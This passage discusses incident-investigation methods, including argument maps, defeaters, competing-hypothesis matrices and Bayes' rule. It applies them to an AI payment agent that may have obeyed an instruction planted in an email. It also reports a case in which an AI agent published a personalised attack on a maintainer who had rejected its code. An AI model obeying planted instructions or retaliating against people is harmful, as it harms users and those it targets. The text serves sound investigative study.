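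Greenwell and Knight show what this approach can add in *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?*, which re-examines the crash of Korean Air Flight 801. The plane hit a hill on its approach to Guam in August 1997, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The NTSB mainly blamed the crew, but it also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had disabled most of a software system that warns air traffic controllers about low-flying aircraft. The system had been producing too many nuisance alerts, so managers blocked all warnings within 54 nautical miles of the radar. Its range was 55 nautical miles, so it could still issue warnings in less than 4 per cent of the area it covered. A simulation indicated that without the block, controllers would have received a warning 64 seconds before impact, which the NTSB considered long enough to act on.

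The NTSB listed the disabled system as a contributing factor but made no recommendation about it. Greenwell and Knight argue that the inquiry stopped too early. The case for safety rested on having several imperfect barriers, any one of which could prevent a crash. The FAA had let individual airports change the software's settings without assessing how each change affected that argument. At Guam, the radio signal that guides an aircraft's descent was also out of service, so two of the barriers were missing before the flight took off. The FAA tightened its procedures after the crash, but in 1998 investigators of a crash at Houston found a wrong altitude setting in the same type of system, an error investigators had already found at Dulles airport in 1994. This is decent evidence that nobody had fixed the underlying problem.

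The company in the payment example has probably never written a safety case, but it was still relying on one: the agent will sometimes make mistakes, and the approval check will catch the expensive ones. Whoever switched off the check that morning removed the second half of that argument. An investigator who started there would ask who is allowed to change the setting and whether anyone has to consider the consequences first.

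A safety case can also be badly argued from the start. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of logical fallacies. Writing out an argument clearly lets outsiders find its mistakes, even though it doesn't make the argument a good one.

### Recording each doubt

Most people who build an argument collect support for it. Eliminative argumentation works the other way round: the investigator lists the reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate, and then tries to remove them one at a time. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, took the idea from Francis Bacon and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen and applied it to safety-critical software. They call a reason for doubt a "defeater", and distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is a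 counterexample to the claim, an undermining defeater casts doubt on a piece of evidence, and an undercutting defeater describes conditions under which the evidence could be correct and the conclusion still wrong. (The last two are both undercutting evidence in the broader sense.)

Their worked example concerns a medical device. The claim is that the markings on its keypad are unambiguous. An expert review found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors. An ordinary safety case might stop there, but Goodenough and colleagues raise six doubts:

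- The experts may have reviewed an old version of the design.
- The review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to expose a problem.
- The users may have been atypical.
- The conditions of use may have been atypical.

In the example, evidence or argument removes the first four of the six doubts. Goodenough and colleagues write this result as "4|6". They read it as "four out of six", but do not treat it as a fraction or a probability. On this view, a successful test supports a claim only to the extent that it removes doubts about it.

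The score can mislead. The payment map contains three direct doubts about the argument for H1: U1, U2 and R1. Suppose the investigator finds the full original transcript, which removes U1, and establishes that another program made the refused payment, which removes R1. The score is now 2|3, which looks good, but U2 remains. The number could have come from the supplier record, and that doubt alone is enough to defeat the finding. An investigator could also raise the score by adding doubts that are easy to remove. Goodenough and colleagues say that the total is less interesting than the doubts that remain, so it seems better to publish the list of doubts without the score.

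People who use defeaters disagree about how far to take them. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) uses them to record doubts about an argument, and the reasoning that confirmed or refuted each one, for later assessors. It describes fully eliminative argumentation, which tries to refute every reason why the main claim could be false, as a "contrary approach". BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical products, used eliminative induction for a certification in 2018 and thought it made the safety case more honest, though the company was judging its own work.

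The record of removed doubts is probably even more useful after an incident than in certification. If the payment leads to a court case two years later, somebody will surely ask whether the software had changed the order of the transcript. The investigator may have checked this in the first week and since left the company. A note of the doubt and the file used to remove it saves a successor from repeating the check.

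### What an arrow means

An arrow from A to B in an argument map can mean either that A is evidence for B or that A causes B. An argument that mixes the two meanings can reach an absurd conclusion even though each link looks sound. In an example from Wieten and colleagues, a smoke machine causes smoke, and smoke is evidence of fire, so anyone who follows the arrows from the smoke machine will conclude that there is a fire.

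Banning one kind of arrow isn't practical, because people naturally use both. Wieten and colleagues cite an experiment by van den Braak and colleagues in which participants often treated testimony as evidence for an event but treated a motive as a cause of the act.

The same mistake could occur in the payment example. Suppose the agent keeps working notes and nobody has found them yet. An investigator might reason as follows:

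- An email that contains an account number typically causes the agent to copy the number into its notes.
- The closed account's number in the notes is evidence that the agent had opened the old supplier record.

Both statements are reasonable, but chaining them makes the planted email count as evidence that the agent opened the supplier record. The main exhibit for H1 then appears to support H3.

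To prevent this, Wieten and colleagues developed the "information graph", in which every link has a label such as "causes" or "is evidence for". They apply a rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: anyone who has inferred one cause of an effect may not use that effect to infer a different cause. If *p* causes *q*, and *q* is evidence for *r*, someone who has observed only *p* may infer *q* but not *r*. The rule also applies when both links are causal, so someone who has inferred smoke from the smoke machine can't then infer a fire from the smoke.

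The restriction ends when someone observes the effect directly. If the notes turn up in a backup and contain the closed account's number, the investigator may use them as evidence that the agent opened the supplier record. The email and the record then stop being links in a chain and become rival explanations of what the investigator has seen.

Information graphs also label background conditions separately, as "enablers". A match needs oxygen to start a fire, but most people wouldn't call the oxygen a cause. Wieten and colleagues follow the psychologists Cheng and Novick, who observed that people usually call something a cause only if it departs from normal circumstances. By that standard, the missing approval check counts as a cause of the £40,000 loss, because somebody had switched the check off that morning. At a company that had never had such a check, its absence would be a background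 condition, even if the payment went through in the same way. The label makes little difference here, because either way the missing check and the planted email are joint inputs to a single causal link, and the formalism doesn't treat inputs to the same link as competitors.

The graphs also have separate links for the two kinds of counter-evidence. Sacco claimed to carry a gun for shooting rabbits. This could be evidence that he did not intend to use it on the officers, which would rebut the third step of the prosecution's argument. Or it could suggest that he reached for the gun to hand it over, which would undercut the inference from the second step to the third. Kadane and Schum's chart doesn't show which reading is meant, but an analyst drawing an information graph has to choose one.

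Drawing the graph and applying the rule removes a class of bad inferences, but it doesn't establish which of the remaining explanations is true. The rule works only if the person who draws the graph labels it correctly. Wieten and colleagues have also used their graphs to help construct Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to the links.

### Different analysts, different maps

A more general objection is that the diagrams depend on the analyst's subjective judgement. Johnson and Holloway acknowledge this, and say that it was sometimes hard to decide which map a finding belonged on. For example, they counted finding 9 against the majority because, if nobody can tell whether the coach left its lane, nobody can prove that the road made it do so. But according to finding 7, the road's layout made the driver see a threat whether or not there was one. The majority's argument doesn't seem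 to require that the coach left its lane, so another analyst could reasonably have left finding 9 off their map.

Hahn and colleagues argue that even a moderately complex text typically has no unique underlying structure for a map to capture. They mapped four papers from a psychological debate about whether people understand frequencies ("40 out of 100") better than probabilities. For the first paper, each analyst worked alone before the group met to reconcile the results. Hahn and colleagues advise analysts to keep the original wording and to prefer generic links such as "supports" to finer distinctions, because each extra label is another chance for the analyst's opinion to influence the map.

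That advice conflicts with Wieten and colleagues' approach. Generic links may well be enough for summarising a scientific debate, but an investigation of causes must at least distinguish "causes" from "is evidence for", or it will be open to the smoke-machine mistake. Investigators should add further labels only when they have a clear need for them.

The usual reply to the charge of subjectivity, which Johnson and Holloway also make, is that a prose report depends just as much on its author's choices, and a map makes those choices easier for others to challenge. This is mostly right, although a neat diagram can look more objective than it is. Johnson and Holloway had to reconstruct other people's reasoning, whereas investigators who draw the map as they work at least know what they meant. Having two investigators map the key inference separately, as Hahn and colleagues did with their first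 paper, would also help, because any difference between the maps would point to a step that needs more work.

Size is a harder problem. Johnson and Holloway chose the simplest notation they could devise, yet by their fifth diagram they had to replace most of the findings with numbers to fit it on the page. Hahn and colleagues report that Rationale, a popular mapping program, shows a small argument clearly but doesn't scale well to larger debates. Engineers' safety cases also become harder to understand and maintain as they grow, according to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*.

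Software can help by hiding detail until the reader asks for it, by showing only one claim and those around it, or by joining several small maps at the claims they share. Hahn and colleagues also suggest leaving out details that nobody disputes. This is sensible for a literature review but risky for an investigation, where a claim such as "the log is complete" may go undisputed until someone finds that entries are missing. It would be safer to keep such details in the map and collapse them.

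None of these measures makes it easy to compare hypotheses. The payment map has ten entries and covers only H1, so H2 and H3 would each need their own map. The matching account number would appear as support on the maps for both H1 and H3, and a reader would have to compare the two maps to notice that it favours neither hypothesis.

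## The case for comparing rival explanations

An investigator has to score the matching account number against both H1 (the planted email) and H3 (the misread supplier record) to notice that it favours neither. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for doing this with a table. Heuer set it out for CIA analysts in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), and the National Academies describe it as perhaps the best-known "structured analytic technique". US law has required intelligence agencies to use such techniques since 2004 (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, 2018).

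Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes how most analysts work. They pick the answer they already suspect, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. This is a weak test, because the evidence usually does support that answer, and most of it fits other answers too. A high temperature, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to narrow down the illness. The geologist Chamberlin's nineteenth-century paper *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* had already warned of a researcher's "parental affection" for a favourite theory and recommended working with several at once.

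Few people can keep several hypotheses in mind while weighing a dozen facts against each, so Heuer puts the work on paper, in eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing.
3. Draw a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Go along each row, marking the item as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each hypothesis.
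4. Remove items that don't help to choose between the hypotheses, and reword, merge or add hypotheses where necessary.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Say in advance which later observations would change the conclusion.

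Heuer also stresses the difference between a disproved hypothesis and one that merely lacks support. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, US intelligence reported no indication that India would test in the near term. But if India was hiding its preparations, analysts shouldn't have expected to see any. Similarly, a company whose logs leave out the emails its agent has read will find no evidence of an instruction planted in an email, whether or not there was one.

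### The payment matrix

The matrix below assumes that the agent's chain of thought never mentions the email and that the agent later said it had used the supplier record. It also assumes that the old version of the model paid this supplier correctly three weeks earlier, when the outdated record was already in the database. "C" means consistent, "I" inconsistent and "II" strongly inconsistent.

| Evidence | H1: planted email | H2: changed behaviour after the update | H3: misread old record |
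|---|---|---|---|
| The account number matches both the email and the old record | C | C | C |
| The email's text comes before the payment command in the transcript | C | C | C |
| The provider updated the model two days earlier | C | C | C |
| The bank refused a payment to this account an hour before the email arrived | II | C | C |
| The chain of thought never mentions the email | I | C | C |
| The agent later said it had used the supplier record | I | C | C |
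| The old version paid this supplier correctly three weeks earlier | C | C | I |
| **Points against (I = 1, II = 2)** | **4** | **0** | **1** |

Step 4 removes the first three rows, which contain the facts that most people would mention first. The refused payment has the most weight of the remaining four, so it is the one to recheck in step 6. If another program had made that payment with the agent's login, H1 would drop to two points and would still be narrowly in last place.

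H2 ranks first, although nobody has tested it. The records that could count against it are missing, such as proof that the old version handled the payment, and "the new version behaved differently" is vague enough to fit almost any evidence. Ranking hypotheses by the evidence against them favors those that are vague or that nobody has investigated. Heuer partly addresses this in step 2, where the analyst asks what should be visible if a hypothesis were true, and why it isn't. For H2, answering that question means going to the provider. Heuer also says that the matrix only helps the analyst think, and that the analyst must make the decision. Here the matrix is probably most useful for listing what to find out next.

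### Rivals for every AI incident

The procedure can't select an explanation that nobody put in the table, and people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities. Their profession influences what they leave out. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, defines an AI security incident as one in which somebody compromises a system through AI-specific attacks. A team that starts from this definition has assumed something like H1 before opening the logs. The developer has its own reasons to prefer some explanations, and it usually gets access to the technical evidence first. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* therefore recommends securing the evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account.

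A standing list of rivals is a cheap precaution. For AI incidents it should contain at least these five:

- **Attack.** Somebody planted instructions or corrupted data.
- **Malfunction.** A component failed, for example by returning an old database entry when asked for the current one.
- **Ambiguous instructions.** The agent did one of the things its instructions could reasonably mean.
- **Learned misbehaviour.** Training gave the model a tendency to act against what its users or developers wanted.
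- **Harm from a system working as designed.** Every component met its specification, and the specification was bad.

In the payment example, H1 is an attack, and H2 could be a malfunction or learned misbehaviour. Going through the list also shows that H3, "The agent misread the record", assumes the agent made a mistake. Its instructions may have said to use "the account on file" when there were two on file, or the company may have configured it to take the first match. Investigators would split H3 into these possibilities at Step 4, because each calls for different evidence and a different repair.

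A case from February 2026 shows how much can depend on including a rival. After a maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, the agent researched the maintainer and published a personalised attack. AI Investigations reports that nobody has reliably identified who was running the agent, and that people dispute whether it acted on its own. The post and its timing would fit a vindictive human operator as well as an unsupervised agent. Someone who considered only the second possibility would find plenty of support for it. (This also suggests a sixth standing rival, deliberate misuse by the operator.)

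The categories can blend, just as H1 and H2 can, so they are better as prompts for step 1 than as ready-made columns.

### What the count leaves out

Mandel and colleagues give an example of how counting can go wrong. Suppose an analyst rates five items of evidence against two hypotheses, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Hypothesis A gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Only the negative ratings count, so B ranks higher, although only one item supports it, and only weakly.

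They suspect that this rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Investigators mostly deal with claims about particular events, such as "this agent obeyed this email". A chain of thought that doesn't mention the email is far from enough to refute that claim.

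The meaning of "consistent" is also unclear. Mandel and colleagues point out that it could refer to how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two go together. In the payment matrix, all three hypotheses get a "C" for the email's place in the transcript. But H1 requires the email to have been in front of the agent, while H2 and H3 only allow it. The email's place therefore slightly favours H1, and the procedure discards this evidence along with the row.

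Correlated evidence causes a different problem. H1 loses one point because the chain of thought never mentions the email, and another because the agent later said it had used the supplier record. If the agent wrote that answer while rereading a transcript that contained its chain of thought, the second item largely repeats the first, and the two together should count as roughly one point. With that correction, and with the refused payment discounted, H1 and H3 would tie at one point each.

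The count's defenders have never claimed that it is very precise. Heuer calls it a rough ranking and suggests that analysts who want more precision could write in each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. *ACH0* (Good, Shrager and colleagues, 2004) describes software, built with Heuer's help, that adds weights. An ordinary inconsistency counts half a point, one point or two points against a hypothesis, depending on whether the evidence has low, medium or high weight, and a strong inconsistency counts double. If the investigator gives the bank's log high weight and the agent's later explanation low weight, leaving the rest at medium, H1 has 5.5 points against it, H2 none and H3 one. These scores reflect the quality of the records much better than the plain count does.

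The software has a second scoring method, which multiplies. An ordinary inconsistency of medium weight reduces a hypothesis's score to 85 per cent of its previous value, and heavier ones reduce it further. The program then rescales the scores to add up to 100 per cent. For the payment example, this gives H1 18 per cent, H2 44 and H3 38. But 85 per cent is just the default, and switching to the program's other setting, 78, changes the scores to 13, 49 and 38 even with no new evidence about the payment. Good and colleagues warn against mistaking these scores for real probabilities. They defend the method on the grounds that proper probabilities need far more information than analysts usually have, and that a simple table is at least easy for colleagues to criticise.

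Pope and Jøsang (2005) go further in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*. In their version, when a hypothesis would produce a piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. The analyst also estimates how common the hypothesis is to begin with, and software then calculates how much each item of evidence helps to distinguish the hypotheses. In an example they borrow from two researchers at MITRE, a US research organisation, krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country suggests uranium enrichment, but oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. An analyst who has to estimate how often krypton turns up without enrichment is less likely to miss the second explanation.

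Asking how common each hypothesis is also fixes a fault that *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) identifies in the ordinary method. The method doesn't use that information, so its ranking can be wrong when some hypotheses were much more likely than others from the start. If agents misread old records every week but rarely go wrong after an update, a single point against H3 shouldn't be enough to put H2 ahead. But an investigator who fills in all these estimates has more or less stopped counting inconsistencies and started comparing likelihoods.

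### Joint causes

None of these refinements deals with causes that act together. Suppose the investigator adds a fourth column, H4, for "someone had disabled the approval check". All the evidence in the matrix is about the choice of account, so nothing counts against H4, and it ties with H2 for first place. Under the multiplying method, H2 falls from 44 per cent to 31. But the investigator already knew that the check was disabled, and that is no reason to doubt H2.

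The matrix produces this nonsensical result because it treats hypotheses as if only one could be true. Heuer's original chapter doesn't require hypotheses to exclude each other, but later versions of the method are stricter. Pope and Jøsang require that exactly one be true, and Good and colleagues caution that hypotheses that can be true together may lead to misleading results.

Philosophers have found it hard to say when explanations compete. Harman's *Competition for Evidential Support* describes a detective working out why a man called Albert died. Strangling and poisoning would normally be rival explanations. "Lack of oxygen to the brain" is also a possible explanation, but it is hardly a rival to strangling, since strangling kills by depriving the brain of oxygen. Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, considers a hypothesis with one cause and another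 that adds a second. The two-cause hypothesis seems to entail the one-cause hypothesis. For example, if the email and the update together caused the payment, then the email was a cause of it, and H1 is true as stated.

Even among the payment example's three main hypotheses, H1 and H3 could both be true. The agent might have trusted the account number because it appeared in both the email and the supplier record. A matrix that forces a choice between H1 and H3 would exclude that explanation. *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity* (Schupbach and Glass, 2017) argues that compatible hypotheses can still compete to some degree, including indirectly through the evidence. For instance, if the payment command had copied a misplaced space found only in the email, H3 would have less left to explain, though the old record could still have played a part.

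One repair is to make the hypotheses exclusive by listing every combination of causes: only the email, only the update, the email with the update, and so on. This is logically sound, but the list grows quickly. Three possible causes give seven combinations with at least one cause present, and adding the disabled check as a fourth gives 15. Heuer warns that more than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable.

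Narrower questions are usually better. "Why did the agent choose this account?" and "why did nobody stop the payment?" can each have a matrix. The disabled check belongs in the second, where it competes with explanations such as "the reviewer approved the payment without reading it". Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain of causes running through the system's design, its circumstances and the agent's own errors, which offers a natural way to divide the questions. Causes from different parts of such a chain don't normally compete. Where two causes of the same choice may have combined, as the email and the old record may have done, the combination should have its own column, and H1 and H3 should each include the word "only".

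Chamberlin recognized this difficulty long before anyone used a matrix to compare hypotheses. According to a summary by SERC, a science-education site at Carleton College, one of his examples was the origin of the Great Lakes, which probably involved stream erosion, glacial erosion and movements of the Earth's crust together. In a case like that, a good investigation keeps several of its hypotheses at the end.

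### Opening up the cells

Each mark in the matrix reduces an argument to a letter or two. *Argumentation in the Intelligence Domain* (Visser, Zografistou et al., 2024) translates the marks back into arguments. A "consistent" mark becomes a chain of inferences from the evidence to the hypothesis. An "inconsistent" mark becomes an attack on the hypothesis or on one of the steps leading to it. In the payment matrix, the "II" for the refused payment becomes an attack on the inference that the agent took the account number from the email. The possibility that another program was using the agent's login becomes an attack on that attack. A reader can then dispute a particular step in the argument instead of only the mark.

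The translation also makes the analyst specify how the hypotheses conflict. "X committed the murder" and "X did not commit the murder" contradict each other, but "X committed the murder" and "Y committed the murder" conflict only if the killer acted alone, which needs its own evidence.

The results depend on what the analyst recorded. If nobody wrote down the reasoning behind a mark, the translation produces only an arrow from the evidence to the hypothesis. Visser and colleagues also read "consistent" as "can be used to support". This gives too much weight to evidence like the account number in the first row of the payment matrix, which would become an argument for all three hypotheses.

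Johansson (2024), in *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis*, prefers to use the two tools separately, comparing the hypotheses first and then drawing an argument map for each of the main ones. This order saves work because investigators don't have to map hypotheses that the comparison has ruled out. But treating the matrix as finished after the comparison is risky, because drawing a map can reveal problems like the doubt about the agent's login, which changes the most important cell in the matrix.

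## The case for assigning probabilities

Investigators who assign probabilities can record that a piece of evidence would be eight times more probable under one hypothesis than under another. A matrix can show that the evidence fits both hypotheses, but not the size of that difference. Probabilities also let investigators combine several pieces of evidence by a fixed rule, so a colleague who disagrees with the result can look for the input that produced it.

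### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising beliefs when evidence comes in. It needs two numbers for each hypothesis. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The investigator multiplies the two for each hypothesis, then divides each product by the total of all the products. The results, called posteriors, add up to 100 per cent. For H1 and a piece of evidence E:

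P(H1 given E) = P(H1) × P(E given H1) ÷ total of the products for all hypotheses

Investigators can easily confuse the likelihood of the evidence under a hypothesis with the posterior probability of the hypothesis. For example, if an agent obeyed a planted email, the email was almost certainly in its context. But finding the email there doesn't establish that the agent obeyed it, because the agent may well have ignored it.

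In the payment example, suppose the investigator starts with 30 per cent for H1 (the planted email), 20 per cent for H2 (changed behaviour after the update) and 50 per cent for H3 (the misread supplier record). H3 starts highest because outdated records often cause mistakes. Suppose also that the bank's log shows no earlier refused payment. In its chain of thought, the agent writes that it is using "the most recent details" but does not give their source. The planted email presented its account number as new, so the investigator estimates that this phrase would be 80 per cent likely under H1, 20 per cent under H2 and 10 per cent under H3.

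| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: planted email | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 73% |
| H2: changed behaviour after the update | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 12% |
| H3: misread old record | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 15% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.33 | 100% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Here it is 8 for H1 against H3 (0.8 ÷ 0.1), and 4 for H1 against H2. The odds of H1 against H3 were 3 to 5 before anyone read the chain of thought, and multiplying by 8 makes them 24 to 5. The matching account number has a ratio of about 1 between H1 and H3, so it barely changes those odds.

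### Counting a statement twice

The next morning a manager asks the agent why it paid that account, and it replies that it used the most recent details. If the investigator treats this as a second piece of evidence with the same likelihoods, the probability of H1 rises from 73 to 94 per cent. That would be correct only if the second statement were independent of the first under each hypothesis. But the agent was rereading its transcript, so it would probably have repeated its reason whichever hypothesis was true. The second statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the probability of H1 should stay at 73 per cent.

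A Bayesian network helps to prevent this mistake. It is a graph of variables with conditional probabilities, which software can use to update beliefs as evidence comes in. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. The investigator in the payment example could draw either of these networks:

```
Two separate sources (wrong here)

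  explanation ──> reason in the chain of thought
       └────────> agent's later answer

One source (right here)

  explanation ──> reason in the chain of thought ──> agent's later answer
```

In the second network, both statements come from the reason in the chain of thought. The probability of any combination of values is the product of three terms: the probability of the explanation, the probability of the reason given the explanation, and the probability of the later answer given the reason. Once the investigator knows what the chain of thought contains, the later answer doesn't change the probabilities of the explanations any further.

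The network can also handle cases in between. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the software had dropped the earlier reasoning, so that the agent answered afresh and the original likelihoods apply. The probability of H1 then rises only slightly, to 76 per cent, because the answer adds little independent evidence.

Leaving out an arrow is a claim that needs defending, just as including one is. The software will calculate 94 per cent from the first network even though that network is wrong, and only someone who knows how the agent produced its second answer can spot the mistake.

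### How far to trust the source

These calculations assume the transcript is accurate. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (Schum, 2013) shows how to account for doubts about a source. The method separates an event from the report of it and gives the source two rates. The hit rate (h) is the probability that the source reports the event if it happened, and the false-positive rate (f) is the probability that it reports the event if it didn't.

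Suppose the account number in the logged payment command has the misplaced space found only in the planted email. The investigator thinks that the command would contain the space 90 per cent of the time under H1 and 1 per cent of the time under H3. With a perfect log, the likelihood ratio would be 90. But the logging software sometimes reformats long numbers. It keeps a real space 95 per cent of the time, and inserts a false one 5 per cent of the time. Schum's formula for the report is:

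[P(event given H1) × (h − f) + f] ÷ [P(event given H3) × (h − f) + f]

With these numbers the ratio is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.05), or about 15. The log looks very reliable, but its errors have cut the ratio by five-sixths, from 90. The false positives cause all of this reduction. If the software lost 5 per cent of real spaces but never inserted one, the ratio would still be 90. A report from this log can never have a ratio above h ÷ f, which is 19, however strong the event itself is as evidence.

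Every further uncertain link in the chain brings the ratio closer to 1. One such link is the possibility that the payment service sometimes adds spaces before the log records anything. Schum found that the effects are hard to guess, because a tiny change in one input can change the ratio drastically, while a large change in another may barely affect it.

The formula also makes the difference between undercutting and rebutting evidence more precise. Undercutting evidence that a source is unreliable lowers the hit rate or raises the false-positive rate, so the ratio moves towards 1. As long as the source is better than chance, the ratio never passes 1, so the report never becomes evidence for the opposite conclusion.

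Schum's main example is the Sacco and Vanzetti trial. A factory worker called Pelser identified Sacco as a man at the scene, and another witness, Wade, would only say that he had seen someone who looked like Sacco. Wade's testimony adds something only to the extent that Pelser might be wrong, since anyone who accepts that Sacco was there already accepts that someone who looked like him was. Evidence can also be stronger in combination. The claim that the fatal bullet came from Sacco's pistol is much more damaging if Sacco fired that pistol during the robbery.

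No statistics exist on how often Pelser was right about such things. But a colleague testified that Pelser had dived under a workbench when the shooting started. That is a good reason to give Pelser a low hit rate, though it isn't direct evidence of who shot the guard. Schum calls such evidence "ancillary" and classified 231 of the 395 items in the case that way. In the payment example, ancillary evidence would include tests of how the logging software treats spaces. An investigator who wants to assign probabilities should probably spend much of the available time on ancillary evidence.

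### Three diagrams of one murder case

*A comparison of graphical methods* (Dawid, Dotto and colleagues, 2024) compares Bayesian networks with two other kinds of diagram, using evidence about the murder of Meredith Kercher, an English student, in Perugia in 2007. An Italian court convicted Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito in 2009, and the country's Supreme Court finally cleared them in 2015. Separate teams worked from the same 49 items from the first trial, all concerning a kitchen knife that the prosecution said was the murder weapon. The teams left out the disputed DNA evidence.

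One team drew Wigmore charts. No item of evidence bore directly on whether the knife had killed Kercher, so the team narrowed the question to whether the knife was consistent with her wounds. Even then, 20 items were irrelevant. One was Knox's statement to her mother that she was worried by news of blood on the knife. A police inspector had lied to Knox about the blood, yet the court had treated her worry as evidence that the knife might be the weapon. The charts also showed that one argument lacked a premise. A defence expert had testified that the weapon entered the larger wound two or three times, which counts against the kitchen knife only if the real weapon was smaller. The charts can't show how strong any of these arguments is.

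The team that built a Bayesian network had to include a variable for the possibility that some other knife was the weapon. It also had to decide which pieces of testimony depended on each other. For instance, the network has no arrows between three experts' statements about whether there was a single knife, and Dawid and colleagues note that this would be unreasonable if the experts had conferred. They suggest that one expert's testimony might have a probability of 0.9 if there was a single knife and 0.2 if there wasn't, but admit that such numbers are rather arbitrary. They left most of the probabilities blank, so the network never produced a probability that the knife was the weapon.

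The third team drew a chain event graph, which shows the possible stories of what happened. Each arrow is the next event in a story, and stories merge at points where everything that could follow is the same. The probability of a story is the product of the probabilities along its path. This graph began with four possibilities: the kitchen knife caused both wounds, neither, only the larger, or only the smaller. It showed the order of events, which the other diagrams didn't. For example, a bloody knife leaves a print on the mattress, someone then washes the knife or doesn't, and then the police collect the blood evidence. But chain event graphs grow very large, and their software is about 30 years behind the software for Bayesian networks.

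A chain event graph would be especially good at showing that some stories in the payment example end early. If the approval check is on and the reviewer rejects the payment, the story stops. The disabled check can therefore appear in every story that ends in a loss, whether under H1, H2 or H3.

Dawid and colleagues conclude that Wigmore charts suit lawyers, Bayesian networks suit forensic scientists and chain event graphs suit the police. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it on any of those groups. The three teams drew different links from the same list of items, and adding probabilities doesn't make the choice of structure less subjective.

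### Whether findings should contain numbers

English judges have disagreed about whether to express the probability of a past event as a percentage. The Court of Appeal rejected the practice in a leading ruling about a fire, *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013). The parties agreed on only three candidate causes, which the trial judgment in *Michael Nulty Deceased and Others v Milton Keynes Borough Council* lists as a discarded cigarette end, arcing from a live cable, and arson. Lord Justice Toulson called it "illusory" to put a percentage on a past event's probability, because the event either happened or didn't, and warned of "pseudo-mathematics". In 2018 the Court of Appeal made the same criticism of a judge who had assigned probabilities of about 10, 45 and 45 per cent to three explanations of a child's death.

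*Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (Hunt and Mostyn, 2019) defends the percentages. Mostyn is a judge who had used them, so he is partly defending his own practice, but the basic reply is convincing. After a tossed coin has landed and been covered, a person who hasn't looked should still be 50 per cent confident that it shows heads, because the percentage describes what that person knows about the coin.

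Mostyn's own case shows what can go wrong without numbers. The court had to decide whether a mother had deliberately turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen. There were two other explanations: a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or nobody had turned it off and another nurse was mistaken. For illustration, Mostyn put the probability that someone had turned it off at 55 per cent. If someone had, the odds were 60 to 40 that it was the student nurse. The three explanations then come out as follows:

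- Nobody turned it off: 45 per cent
- The student nurse turned it off by accident: 33 per cent (0.55 × 0.6)
- The mother turned it off deliberately: 22 per cent (0.55 × 0.4)

A lawyer had asked the court to take the questions in order. The court would first have found that someone turned the oxygen off, then treated that as certain and chosen between the student nurse and the mother. This would have ruled out the most probable of the three explanations. An investigator makes the same mistake by deciding that the agent probably read the planted email and then treating that as a fact.

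WLR Daily's *Milton Keynes Borough Council v Nulty, decd and others* (2013) summarises the Court of Appeal's ruling as saying that a cause doesn't become probable just because the other possible causes are much less likely. The court was right, since the most likely of three explanations can easily have a probability below 50 per cent. Hunt and Mostyn think that judges can compare explanations first and then use probability to check whether the best one is good enough.

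### The search for Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The wreck's location was fixed but unknown, and after two years of failed searches the French accident investigators asked for a probability map of where it might be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain how they made the map in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*.

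They began with three estimates of where the plane had come down. The first spread the probability evenly over a circle with a radius of 40 nautical miles, the second used the pattern of nine earlier crashes, and the third traced the drift of recovered bodies backwards. They weighted these at 35, 35 and 30 per cent, by judgement. Then they used Bayes' rule to lower the probability of each area already searched, according to how likely the search was to have found the wreck if it was there.

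The underwater beacons on the plane's two recorders were the main difficulty. Ships had listened for them and heard nothing. Stone and colleagues estimated that each beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash, and that the ships had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a working beacon within range. The chance of detecting at least one beacon was therefore 92 per cent if they survived or failed independently, and 72 per cent if they survived or failed together. The agent's two statements raised the same question of dependence. Stone and colleagues settled on 77 per cent, closer to the figure for full dependence. They still had doubts, so they drew a second map assuming that neither beacon had worked.

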